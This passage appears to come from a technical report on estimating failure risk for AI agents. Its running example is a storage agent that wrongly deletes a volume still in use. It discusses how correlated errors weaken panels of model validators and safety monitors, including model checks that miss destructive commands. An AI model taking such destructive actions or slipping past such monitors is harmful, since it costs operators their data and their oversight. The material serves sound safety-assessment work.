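Here Fᵢ is 1 when validator i judges a change wrongly and 0 otherwise. The correlation ρ is 0 if the two validators' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. For two checks with the same miss rate p, the joint miss rate is p² + ρp(1 − p), so the earlier example with β = 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18. The software rejects any panel containing a pair whose correlation exceeds a set limit, and the limit is lower for riskier changes.

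The formula counts wrongly rejecting a safe change as an error too, although only wrongful approvals lead to harm. The estimates are also based on little data. He and Yu set aside 100 scenarios for calibration, 30 of them unsafe. They estimate correlations separately for three domains, so each estimate relies on about ten unsafe scenarios.

They tested the system on 500 synthetic scenarios in Kubernetes (software that manages groups of machines), databases, and access and network security. They labelled 310 as safe, 150 as unsafe and 40 as ambiguous. On the scenarios not used for calibration, an agent reviewing its own proposals approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes and rejected 8.7% of the safe ones. The panel approved 0.3% of the unsafe changes and rejected 3.1% of the safe ones.

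If three validators each approved 18.5% of unsafe changes independently, all three would approve about 0.6% of them (0.185³). The panel approved only 0.3%, but this does not show that its errors were independent. The 18.5% comes from an agent checking its own work, while the validators had specialist instructions and vetoes, so each may have made fewer errors. The panels also had two, four or seven members rather than three. Finally, the difference between 0.3% and 0.6% is not statistically clear, because 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.8%.

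The comparison with panels of identical models is more informative about dependence. Identical-model panels of the same sizes approved 21.0% of unsafe changes, no better than the single agent. He and Yu used a small, fast model for these panels, so part of the difference from the mixed panel comes from model quality. But in their simulation, perfectly correlated copies also approve 21.0%, while uncorrelated copies approve only 4.9%. The simulated rate for the mixed panel rises from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at a correlation of 1.

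All these results exclude the ambiguous scenarios. One involves changing a database password without evidence that the programs using it are ready. He and Yu argue that a cautious validator should reject such a change or ask for help, but that it cannot simply be labeled safe or unsafe. Excluding these scenarios makes the error rates well defined but also removes the cases in which every validator lacks the same fact. The quarterly volume would arguably be such a case, since 32 days of usage data cannot show whether it is needed.

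### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

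These agreement rates do not translate directly into joint miss rates. A check that can only approve or reject has just one way to be wrong about an unsafe proposal, so what matters is whether two checks are wrong about the same proposals. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

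k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In He and Yu's simulation, their mixed panel has an unsafe approval rate between 0.4% and 0.8% at this level of correlation.

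Yang's study is closer to the storage example because it tests checks on agents' actions. It contains 560 actions that a check should block, including destructive commands and password leaks. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of them. 5.2% of the actions were missed by both, almost five times the 1.1% expected if the misses were independent. In the beta-factor model this corresponds to β ≈ 0.46, more than four times the top of the range for field equipment. Some of that dependence may arise only because some actions are harder to judge than others. Yang's estimates of this share range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method, and the data are insufficient to determine which is right.

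A fixed set of 174 text-matching rules combined much better with a model. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the Claude models missed 10.5%, but both missed just 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. A more accurate check does not necessarily add more to a pair or a panel. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell by a fifth, but every panel of three models already caught every additional action the new rules stopped.

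The evidence on whether variety among models helps is mixed. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between models from different families, only slightly below the 0.44 or so within families. Yang found no clear advantage from mixing vendors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success by measuring differences in how 38 models arrange their text. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was about half as high among the most different pairs as among the most similar. They have not yet tested whether choosing models that differ in this way makes a panel more reliable.

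People's errors appear to overlap less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three vendors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A human approver may therefore add more independent protection than another model with the same miss rate, but much of that advantage disappears if the approver relies on the agent's summary.

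The most obvious dependence arises when the same model writes a plan and checks it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews an experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks and then judged the plans. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans. GPT-4 is old, so this rate may not apply to current models, but a conventional program can check each plan against the rules of the task, whichever model writes it.

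Rules and models are not always close to independent. Yang also tried them on 558 risky code snippets from another team, and most of the snippets got past every check. On this set, the pairs of rules and models were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. None of Yang's tests included an attacker who tried to get past both checks. The tests also gave the checks only the text of each action, so they do not show what happens when a false record elsewhere misleads both. In the storage example, a text-matching rule and a language model would both pass the quarterly volume if they relied on its label.

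## How much testing can support a small failure probability

The storage example's figure of one permanent loss per 100,000 proposals came from invented inputs. A company with a real agent would need tests to support such a figure, and the number of tests depends mainly on how small a probability the company wants to claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each of n trials fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. To find a 95% upper bound, the analyst looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

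(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If p were higher than 3/n, a clean run of that length would have less than a 5% chance. The probability that p is below 3/n also depends on what the analyst believed before the test, so it need not be 95%.

To show directly that the failure probability is at most 0.00001, the company needs about 300,000 trials without a loss. Its agent makes 10,000 proposals a year, so this would take 30 years of live operation. If one loss occurred in n trials, the upper bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and the company would need about 474,000 trials. An operator's claim of zero incidents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many actions it covers.

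Published safety tests of language models are much shorter than this. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none in a test of that size. Ruling out that rate takes about 3,000 prompts with no harmful answers, and the largest test suite in the review has 2,100.

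An analyst can reduce the number of trials by proving that most inputs cannot cause the failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that if the unproven inputs make up a share w of the workload, the required number of trials falls by a factor of 1/w. Suppose software can confirm for 98% of proposed deletions that a usable copy of the volume exists in separate storage. The company then needs 6,000 clean trials rather than 300,000, all drawn from the other 2%.

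### Testing the barriers one at a time

A modest failure rate takes far less testing to support. If the company restores 59 deleted volumes from backup without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the backup's failure rate is at most 5%, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Similarly, 29 clean trials support the 10% assumed for the deletion window, 14 support the 20% assumed for the policy check, and 5 support the 50% assumed for the human approver, for a total of 107 trials. Together, the four barriers are supposed to let through 0.0005 of unsafe proposals. Supporting that rate by testing them as a single system would take 3/0.0005 = 6,000 unsafe proposals without a loss.

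To get this saving, the company has to assume that each rate still applies to proposals that got past the earlier barriers, and that the 59 restored volumes resemble the ones its agent would wrongly delete. Combining the four bounds also lowers confidence, because each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. To keep 95% confidence in all four together, the company would need 86 clean restores instead of 59, and more trials of the other barriers.

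A barrier also has little chance of passing unless its true failure rate is lower than the claimed rate. A policy check that misses 20% of unsafe proposals would get through 14 trials without a miss only about 4% of the time. The company would normally see some misses and need a larger sample to estimate the miss rate.

The saving disappears without an assumption about how failures depend on one another. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2020 result that, for systems that fail only when every component fails, the 95% bound is 3 divided by the total number of clean component tests. This is because if all four barriers fail together on some share of unsafe proposals, every test of any one barrier has at least that chance of revealing a failure. The 107 separate tests therefore give no tighter a bound than 107 tests of the whole system would, which is 2.8% rather than 0.05%.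 To reach 0.05%, the company would again need 6,000 tests, however it divided them among the barriers.

### The limits described in 1993

Engineers who assess aircraft software have long faced much stricter targets, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of failure-free operation can prove. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, and has seen no failure in time t₀, they derived

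P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. After one year without a loss, an observer of this kind should give the storage agent even odds of a second. After nine years without a loss, the chance of a tenth is 90%. For even odds of a billion hours without a loss, the observer would first have to watch a billion loss-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

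Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from outside the test. If a developer's last n systems all met their target, and the observer again starts with no view, the probability that the next one will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is useful but not close to certainty. They also found that repairing faults has diminishing returns. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long, because the faults that appear often are found and removed first.

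Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would be expected to run before the first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected time is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time drops to 1.32 years.

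The storage agent is close to this exception, since 10,000 proposals a year is little more than one an hour. If a simulated proposal takes a minute, 100 machines can run 300,000 of them in about two days. Making the simulation realistic is harder. Littlewood and Strigini later reviewed their own argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether the test environment and the software judging the results could be trusted. A simulated storage account with no quarterly jobs would never test the agent on its hardest case. And if the judging software checked for complaints one week after each deletion, it would count the loss of the quarterly volume as a success.

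Littlewood and Strigini say that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget for testing. They reject other writers' use of the 1993 paper as proof that nobody can demonstrate a probability below 0.0001 or 0.00001.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, an analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it as test results arrive. A strong prior can reduce the amount of testing needed, but few people could justify a complete distribution. They might be able to justify one statement about it, such as "we are 75% confident that the failure probability is no more than 0.00001". *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*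 for this situation. The analyst considers every prior consistent with that statement and reports the least favourable conclusion that follows from any of them.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use this 75% statement in an example where the system has to meet a looser bound of 0.0001. The worst prior puts 75% of its probability at exactly 0.00001, the least reliable value that the statement allows for a good system. It puts the other 25% just above 0.0001, because a system that only narrowly misses the bound is the kind of bad system most likely to pass a long test. After n clean trials, the confidence that the system meets the bound is

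0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

| Clean trials | Confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% |
| 20,500 | 95% |
| 38,900 | 99% |

The rule of three would require about 30,000 clean trials for this bound, so the prior belief reduces the testing by roughly a third. For a bound of 0.00001, the company would need to start with 75% confidence in a bound of 0.000001 and still run about 205,000 clean trials. The company also needs a source for the initial 75%, which is often expert judgement.

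A complete prior can make a system look better than the evidence justifies. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that the next 46 demands will succeed. If the assessor's prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor commits to only a few features of that prior, the number rises to 46,861, so most of the apparent strength of the first result came from the shape of the prior rather than from the tests. One failure raises the two totals to 9,229 and 52,320. With some weaker partial beliefs, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

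### Importance sampling for rare outputs

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a safe proposal thousands of times and an unsafe one once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate such rare outputs without waiting for them to appear. They use *importance sampling*, which draws samples from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the change. For a given request c, the method has five steps:

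1. Build an unsafe version of the model. The researchers average the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, then add the difference between the averages to its activations while it writes.
2. Adjust the unsafe version so that harmful outputs become common but still resemble what the original would write. For example, it can write only the opening words and leave the rest to the original model.
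3. Draw k outputs x₁, …, xₖ from the unsafe version and have a judge mark each as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0).
4. For each output, divide the probability p that the original model would write it by the probability q that the unsafe version would.
5. Average the results:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

Suppose that 50 of 500 outputs from the unsafe version are harmful, and that each of the 50 is 1,000 times more likely under that version than under the original model. Each harmful output then gets a weight of 0.001, so the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. If we instead sampled 500 outputs from the original and none were harmful, we could conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. The weighted estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every output that the original can.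 But if the two versions differ too much, a few outputs with very large weights can dominate the result.

Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples. The experiments also show why checking a single answer per request is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests, but with 10,000 samples per request it produced at least one harmful answer for 74%.

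Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of harm. For one request to Phi-4, a paraphrase raised it from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one phrasing of a storage request would therefore be a poor guide to the risk of another. Estimates for a large sample of phrasings are more useful. When the researchers divided 7,725 paraphrases into two groups, the estimates from the smaller group predicted the worst cases in the larger group well.

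The method is not ready for the storage agent. It requires access to the model's weights, which companies that rent a commercial model usually lack, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the estimate. All the experiments used single-turn queries and models that do not reason before answering, whereas an agent proposes a deletion after many tool calls. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, which multiplies the ratios p/q across turns and requires a simulated user. An agent would also need a simulated storage system, and a product of many ratios could vary so much that the method would no longer reduce the number of samples needed. Even a successful estimate would cover only the rate of unsafe proposals, not whether later barriers stop them.

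### An error budget for several stages

*Conformal risk control* uses labelled examples to check whether a system's average error rate stays within a set limit. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a *cascade*, in which a cheap model answers first and, if its confidence is too low, passes the question to a more expensive one.

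They set an error budget α for the whole cascade, which limits the probability that a random question receives a wrong answer that some stage has accepted. Since at most one stage accepts an answer to any question, two stages can never be responsible for the same error. The contributions of the stages therefore add up exactly:

system risk = Σ P(stage k accepts its answer and the answer is wrong)

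The designers can divide the system's risk budget α into a smaller budget αₖ for each stage. Suppose a stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong. Its error rate among accepted answers is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the system's risk, which is measured over all 100 questions. The stages' contributions add up to the system's risk even if the stages make similar mistakes, so the designers don't have to assume independence, as they would if they multiplied miss rates.

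To certify a stage, Sun and colleagues run the cascade on n new labelled questions and require

(wrong answers accepted at the stage + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ αₖ

The extra error comes from counting the next question as wrong. Even with no errors in testing, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so a stage with a budget of 0.00001 needs at least 99,999 questions. This is about a third of the number from the rule of three because the guarantee is weaker. The guarantee limits the error rate averaged over all the test sets the designers might have drawn, but does not give 95% confidence about the cascade they deploy.

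The experiments used much looser budgets. The main results, on three question-answering benchmarks, are for a budget of 45%, and the actual rates of accepted errors ranged from 17% to 35%. The lowest budgets that passed were 30% to 40%, depending on the benchmark. The cascade's middle model, used alone, was also more accurate and cheaper than the certified cascade on all three benchmarks.

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the test questions and the next real question would not change their joint probabilities. The designers must also fix the thresholds and budgets before they look at the certification data. Benchmark questions fit these conditions well because each has a known answer and a wrong answer to one does not change the next.

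Storage deletions are harder on both counts because a deletion changes the system the agent sees next, and the company may learn the correct label for a volume only at the end of the quarter. The additive rule could still help if the company sent each proposal to one of several approval routes, such as a rule for test volumes and a person for everything else, because each permanent loss would then belong to exactly one route. *CORA* (2026) comes closer to this setting by using conformal risk control to limit the rate of harmful actions that a phone-operating agent executes, but it notes that changing conditions and dependence over time make such guarantees harder. Sun and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

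### Changes that invalidate the evidence

A new model version can make old test results irrelevant. Samani and Atkeson advise estimating reliability again after each model update or move to a new machine, and recording what else changed. In one of their cases, engineers moved agents that control 3D printing to a new printer, but the agents' documentation changed too, so it was difficult to tell what had caused any difference. If the storage company replaces its model every six months, each version handles only 5,000 live proposals. If none of them fails, the results support a bound of 0.06% for that version, sixty times the target. Earlier tests of the backup remain useful only if the new model wrongly deletes the same kinds of volume as the old one.

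A change in workload can raise the risk even when the model stays the same. Suppose permanent losses occur only when a proposal involves a rarely used volume, at a rate of 0.0005 per such proposal. If 2% of proposals involve those volumes, the overall rate is 0.00001. If the company then buys a business with many seasonal jobs and the share rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 0.0001. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that engineers had no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

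Repeated trials may also contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose the company runs 3,000 scenarios 100 times each, for a total of 300,000 trials. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, only 3,000 of those trials are independent, and the bound is 0.1% rather than 0.001%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) identifies another source of dependence, which is that each step an agent takes depends on what came before it.

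Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor gives any weight to the possibility that test outcomes are positively correlated, a long enough run without failures eventually lowers confidence in the 0.0001 bound. Such a run begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the judging software is missing failures. Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor has good reason to think the system may contain no faults at all, which might be true of a short policy rule but is hard to argue for a language model. The company could reduce doubt about the judging software by deliberately destroying some test volumes and confirming that the software records each loss.

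## Expert analysis: finding failure paths and supplying missing numbers

Testing can show how often a known kind of failure occurs, but someone first has to think of that failure. The quarterly volume is in the storage example only because an analyst knew that some jobs run four times a year. An event tree or fault tree drawn without that knowledge would leave out an important route to permanent loss. Engineers therefore ask experts to find failure paths before they cause an accident, and also to estimate probabilities that nobody has measured.

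### Working through the components

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst lists every component, asks how each one can fail, and works out what each failure would do to the rest of the system. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Traditional Hazard Analysis* lists it with fault trees and event trees among the traditional qualitative methods. A quantitative version, FMECA, also ranks failures by how critical they are. Part of the worksheet for the storage example might look like this.

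| Component | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check | Reads an out-of-date label | Passes the deletion of a volume in use |
| Human approver | Approves the whole list after reading the first page | An unsafe deletion runs |
| Deletion window | Retention rule leaves out some volumes | The deletion is final at once |
| Backup | Copy is unreadable | Nobody can restore the data |

FMEA suits parts that break in familiar ways, such as a backup. Analysts have less experience with how agents fail. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting list of six failure modes for groups of agents within one organisation. Two would apply directly to a panel of model validators: agents built on similar models can share blind spots, and agents can reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. The other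 four are errors that spread from agent to agent, failed communication, wrong assumptions about what another agent knows, and individually sensible goals that lead to a poor joint result. The paper also warns that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so an analyst who examines one component at a time may miss the danger.

### Unsafe control actions and missing feedback

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) looks at control instead. A *controller*, which can be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about its state. The analyst works in four steps:

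1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, their commands and their feedback.
3. Ask when each command would be unsafe.
4. Look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe command or stop a necessary one from working.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a hazard in the *STPA Handbook* as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. A system can stay in such a state for weeks before any harm occurs, which gives engineers time to notice and correct it.

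STPA recognises four types of unsafe control action. Applied to the command "delete this volume", they give the following hazards.

| Type | Storage example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The agent leaves customer records in place after their legal retention limit | The company holds personal data that it had to erase |
| An action is wrong or inadequate | The agent deletes the quarterly volume because it looks idle | Live data exists only in the deletion window and the backup |
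| An action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a volume before its snapshot is complete | The snapshot lacks some of the latest data |
| An action stops too soon or continues too long | The agent keeps working through an old approved list after a team has started using one of the volumes again | A volume in use is still in the queue for deletion |

The first row adds the harm that results when the agent fails to propose a deletion it should have proposed. The event tree could not include this harm because the tree starts with an unsafe proposal.

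Google had an outage in 2021 that closely resembles the second row. In a USENIX article, Google engineers describe a program that reduced a service's quota of computing resources whenever the service consistently used less than its allowance. The program received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service, and it calculated a new quota below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it sent no notice that the change was pending. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

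A deletion window is the same kind of delay, and it protects the quarterly volume only if the owner learns of the deletion in time. An STPA analyst would therefore require the storage system to notify the owner and to wait until someone confirms that the volume is no longer needed before starting the seven-day countdown.

*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) shows where to look for such gaps. In its exercise, an engineer has to roll back a software release that is harming users, but the rollback does not happen. The engineer may see the errors but doubt that the old version still works. The monitoring may miss the fault because its test requests never reach the faulty part of the service. A freeze on production changes may block the command. Or the service may reject the command because someone has repaired the live system by hand and the software avoids overwriting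 such repairs.

According to Thomas and colleagues, a team spent 26 engineer-hours on STPA and found seven critical flaws in a design that was approved and ready to ship. The engineers writing for USENIX report hundreds of scenarios from analyses that each took a few engineer-weeks. Both reports come from advocates of STPA, and neither compares its results with what FMEA would have found in the same time. Still, the short times suggest that it would be practical for a company to analyse its storage agent this way.

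A language model can do some of this work, but it makes mistakes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including citing safety standards that do not exist and writing requirements too vague to test. The tool it describes creates an entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill it in or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a combination but does not ensure that its answers are good. When Tetteh and colleagues had models analyse the tool's own design, a strong pair of models recovered all eight rules for operating it safely, while a weaker pair recovered three.

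### The case against component failure rates

Many supporters of STPA think probabilistic assessment misrepresents how accidents happen in complex systems. Nancy Leveson of MIT, who developed the theory behind STPA, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that engineers confuse safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it meets its specification. A system made entirely of reliable components can still be unsafe and suffer losses, because the specifications may be wrong.

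Slides from AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, apply this criticism to fault trees, event trees and FMEA. These methods assume that accidents come from chains of component failures, so analysts assess the reliability of each component separately and combine the results. The Google engineers argue that most accidents in complex systems come from interactions between components that all work as designed. They add that the choice of first event in a chain is subjective. An outage could be traced to a bug, a change to a limit, or a decision years earlier to automate the task.

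The quarterly volume fits this argument well. The policy check, the approver and the deletion window all follow their rules. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, the backup system then correctly deletes the last copy. The data is lost although no component failed, so an analyst who multiplied these components' failure rates would have missed the risk.

The argument is strong against failure rates from specifications or hardware records, but weaker against rates based on outcomes. A check's miss rate counts every unsafe proposal that gets through, even when the check followed its rule. A test with a realistic share of quarterly volumes would therefore include this failure, but the tester has to know that such volumes exist, which STPA can reveal.

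Leveson's followers would rather remove a hazard than estimate its probability. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues that although engineers usually cannot predict every accident, they can prevent whole classes of them by simplifying a system, separating its parts or adding interlocks.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply this approach to a calendar agent. The agent moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, then reveals the appointment in its email to coworkers. Both the calendar and the email tool work correctly, and the harm comes from using them together. Doshi and colleagues use STPA to write requirements and turn them into rules that software outside the model enforces. The rules block some combinations of tool calls, require others, allow others without user confirmation, and send doubtful ones to the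 user. In a formal model, an automated search of every sequence up to a fixed length found no leak of private data once the rules were in force, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

A similar rule for storage would block any deletion unless a verified copy exists elsewhere. That would protect the quarterly volume more than a better estimate of the approver's miss rate would. But the guarantee holds only if the software has accurate information. Doshi and colleagues rely on labels that mark data as private or public, and a wrong label would make their rules fail, just as it makes the policy check fail.

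### Strategies from nuclear safety

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, object to probabilistic assessment on practical grounds. The method works when analysts can list the possible outcomes and mainly need to estimate their probabilities. They argue that systems built on language models are too new and complex for such a list, especially when an attacker can adapt to each defence.

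They propose more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields, few of which need a probability. Some are already common in software, such as layered defences and gradual deployment. They consider others rare or new in AI, including FMECA and the *checkride*, in which an experienced co-pilot evaluates each new operator. Whenever a storage company changes the model inside its agent, an engineer could supervise the new version's first few hundred deletions as a checkride. The catalogue also includes dispersed storage, which would fix the problem of keeping backups on the same volume as the data.

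The evidence that the catalogue helps is limited. In an earlier study, reviewers applied it to a working system that answered questions from a knowledge base and sometimes made up facts. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, which had already considered or adopted another 31%. The study relied on reviewers' opinions of usefulness and did not consider security against attackers. Gutfraind and Bier warn that overlapping safety systems can add new failure modes, as at Three Mile Island. They expect probabilistic methods to become more useful as data accumulates.

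### The reply from probabilistic assessment

Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They point out that an AI system lacks components with known failure rates, that its behaviour can change over time, and that it may fail in ways its designers never considered. They would prefer a proof of safety to any estimate, but most systems come without a proof, and somebody still has to decide whether to use them. Wisakanto and colleagues think current assessments already depend on assumptions about risk, many of them undocumented.

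They propose that assessors write those assumptions down and estimate probability and severity in broad bands. To find hazards, assessors list a system's capabilities, what it knows and what its surroundings allow it to do. They then trace paths forward from these features and backward from possible harms. For the storage agent, they might start with its permission to delete volumes and look for every harm that this permission makes possible. The framework is meant for harms to society, so most of its categories are broader than a storage team needs.

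The two sides disagree most about what to do with a scenario once they have found it. If a company can cheaply make the scenario impossible, as with misplaced backups, it hardly needs a probability. But a list of hundreds of scenarios doesn't show which to fix first, and some hazards will remain whatever the company does. To choose between a longer deletion window and a second approver, the company needs at least a rough estimate of how much each would reduce the risk. It can therefore use STPA to find the failure paths and remove the worst, then estimate the probability of those that remain.

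### Asking experts for probabilities

Some of those probabilities will come from people rather than tests. *Structured elicitation* is a set procedure for collecting such judgements. One version, the IDEA protocol, is named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts first work alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess for each quantity, and their confidence that the true value lies in the range. They then discuss their reasons together and revise their answers, and the analyst combines the revised answers.

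The method used to combine experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. If one expert puts the probability of a failure at one in 1,000 and another at one in 100,000, the ordinary average is about one in 2,000. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is one in 10,000.

Averaging each input separately across experts can also understate risk. Suppose a pessimistic expert thinks the policy check misses 30% of unsafe proposals and the approver accepts 80% of those, while an optimist estimates 10% and 20%. The average inputs are 20% and 50%, as in the storage example, and their product is 10%. But the pessimist expects 24% of unsafe proposals to pass both checks and the optimist expects 2%, for an average of 13%. The analyst should therefore calculate a result for each expert before averaging.

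An expert is well *calibrated* if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Of 20 ranges given with 90% confidence, about 18 should contain the true value. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those whose ranges are accurate and narrow. The storage company could ask its experts what share of volumes that were idle for 32 days last year came back into use within six months, then check their answers against its records.

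No practical number of test questions can show that someone is well calibrated about events with a probability of one in 100,000. It is better to ask experts about the moderate probabilities along the failure path, such as the probability that an owner would notice a missing volume within a week. Estimating how often approvers make mistakes is a separate field that uses methods from studies of human error.

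### A 2025 method, with language models as estimators

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build a full risk estimate from expert judgements. Their subject is misuse, and they have mainly applied the method to criminals and states that use language models in cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative attack scenarios.
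2. Break each into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the probability of success at each step, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of a model's ability, which for now are mostly benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model of a given ability.
6. Combine the answers by *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result, giving a range of outcomes.

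In the simulation, each draw uses the answers of a single expert, which avoids the averaging problem above. All experts have equal weight.

To check their review process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities that they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. A storage company could repeat this test with little effort, although one reviewer is a very small sample.

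A single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models to make the estimates. They used a language model to write detailed profiles of cybersecurity specialists, had a model answer as each of five specialists, and averaged the answers. They instructed the model to analyse what the benchmark task required before estimating, and then to check its first answer for overconfidence.

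The simulated experts' estimates passed several tests. They reflected which tasks were harder, showed higher risk when the attacker's model was more capable, and changed sensibly when defences were stronger. Estimates of the same models' effect based on two different benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. The simulated experts' estimates also closely followed the pattern of those from one of two human expert groups.

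These tests mainly show that the estimates are consistent, and consistent estimates can still be wrong. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods may agree and both be mistaken. Five profiles of one model also probably provide less information than five independent experts, since even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In the storage example, language models would be more useful for suggesting why an estimate might be wrong than for supplying the final number.

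Much of the method carries over to operational mistakes. A storage company can break risk into frequency, probability and damage, ask experts for ranges rather than single numbers, and combine the ranges by simulation. Suppose tests have settled the approver's rate, but the other four inputs to the original estimate of 0.00001 are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 3^√4 = 9. If the same expert is too optimistic about all four, the result could be too low by a factor of 3⁴ = 81.

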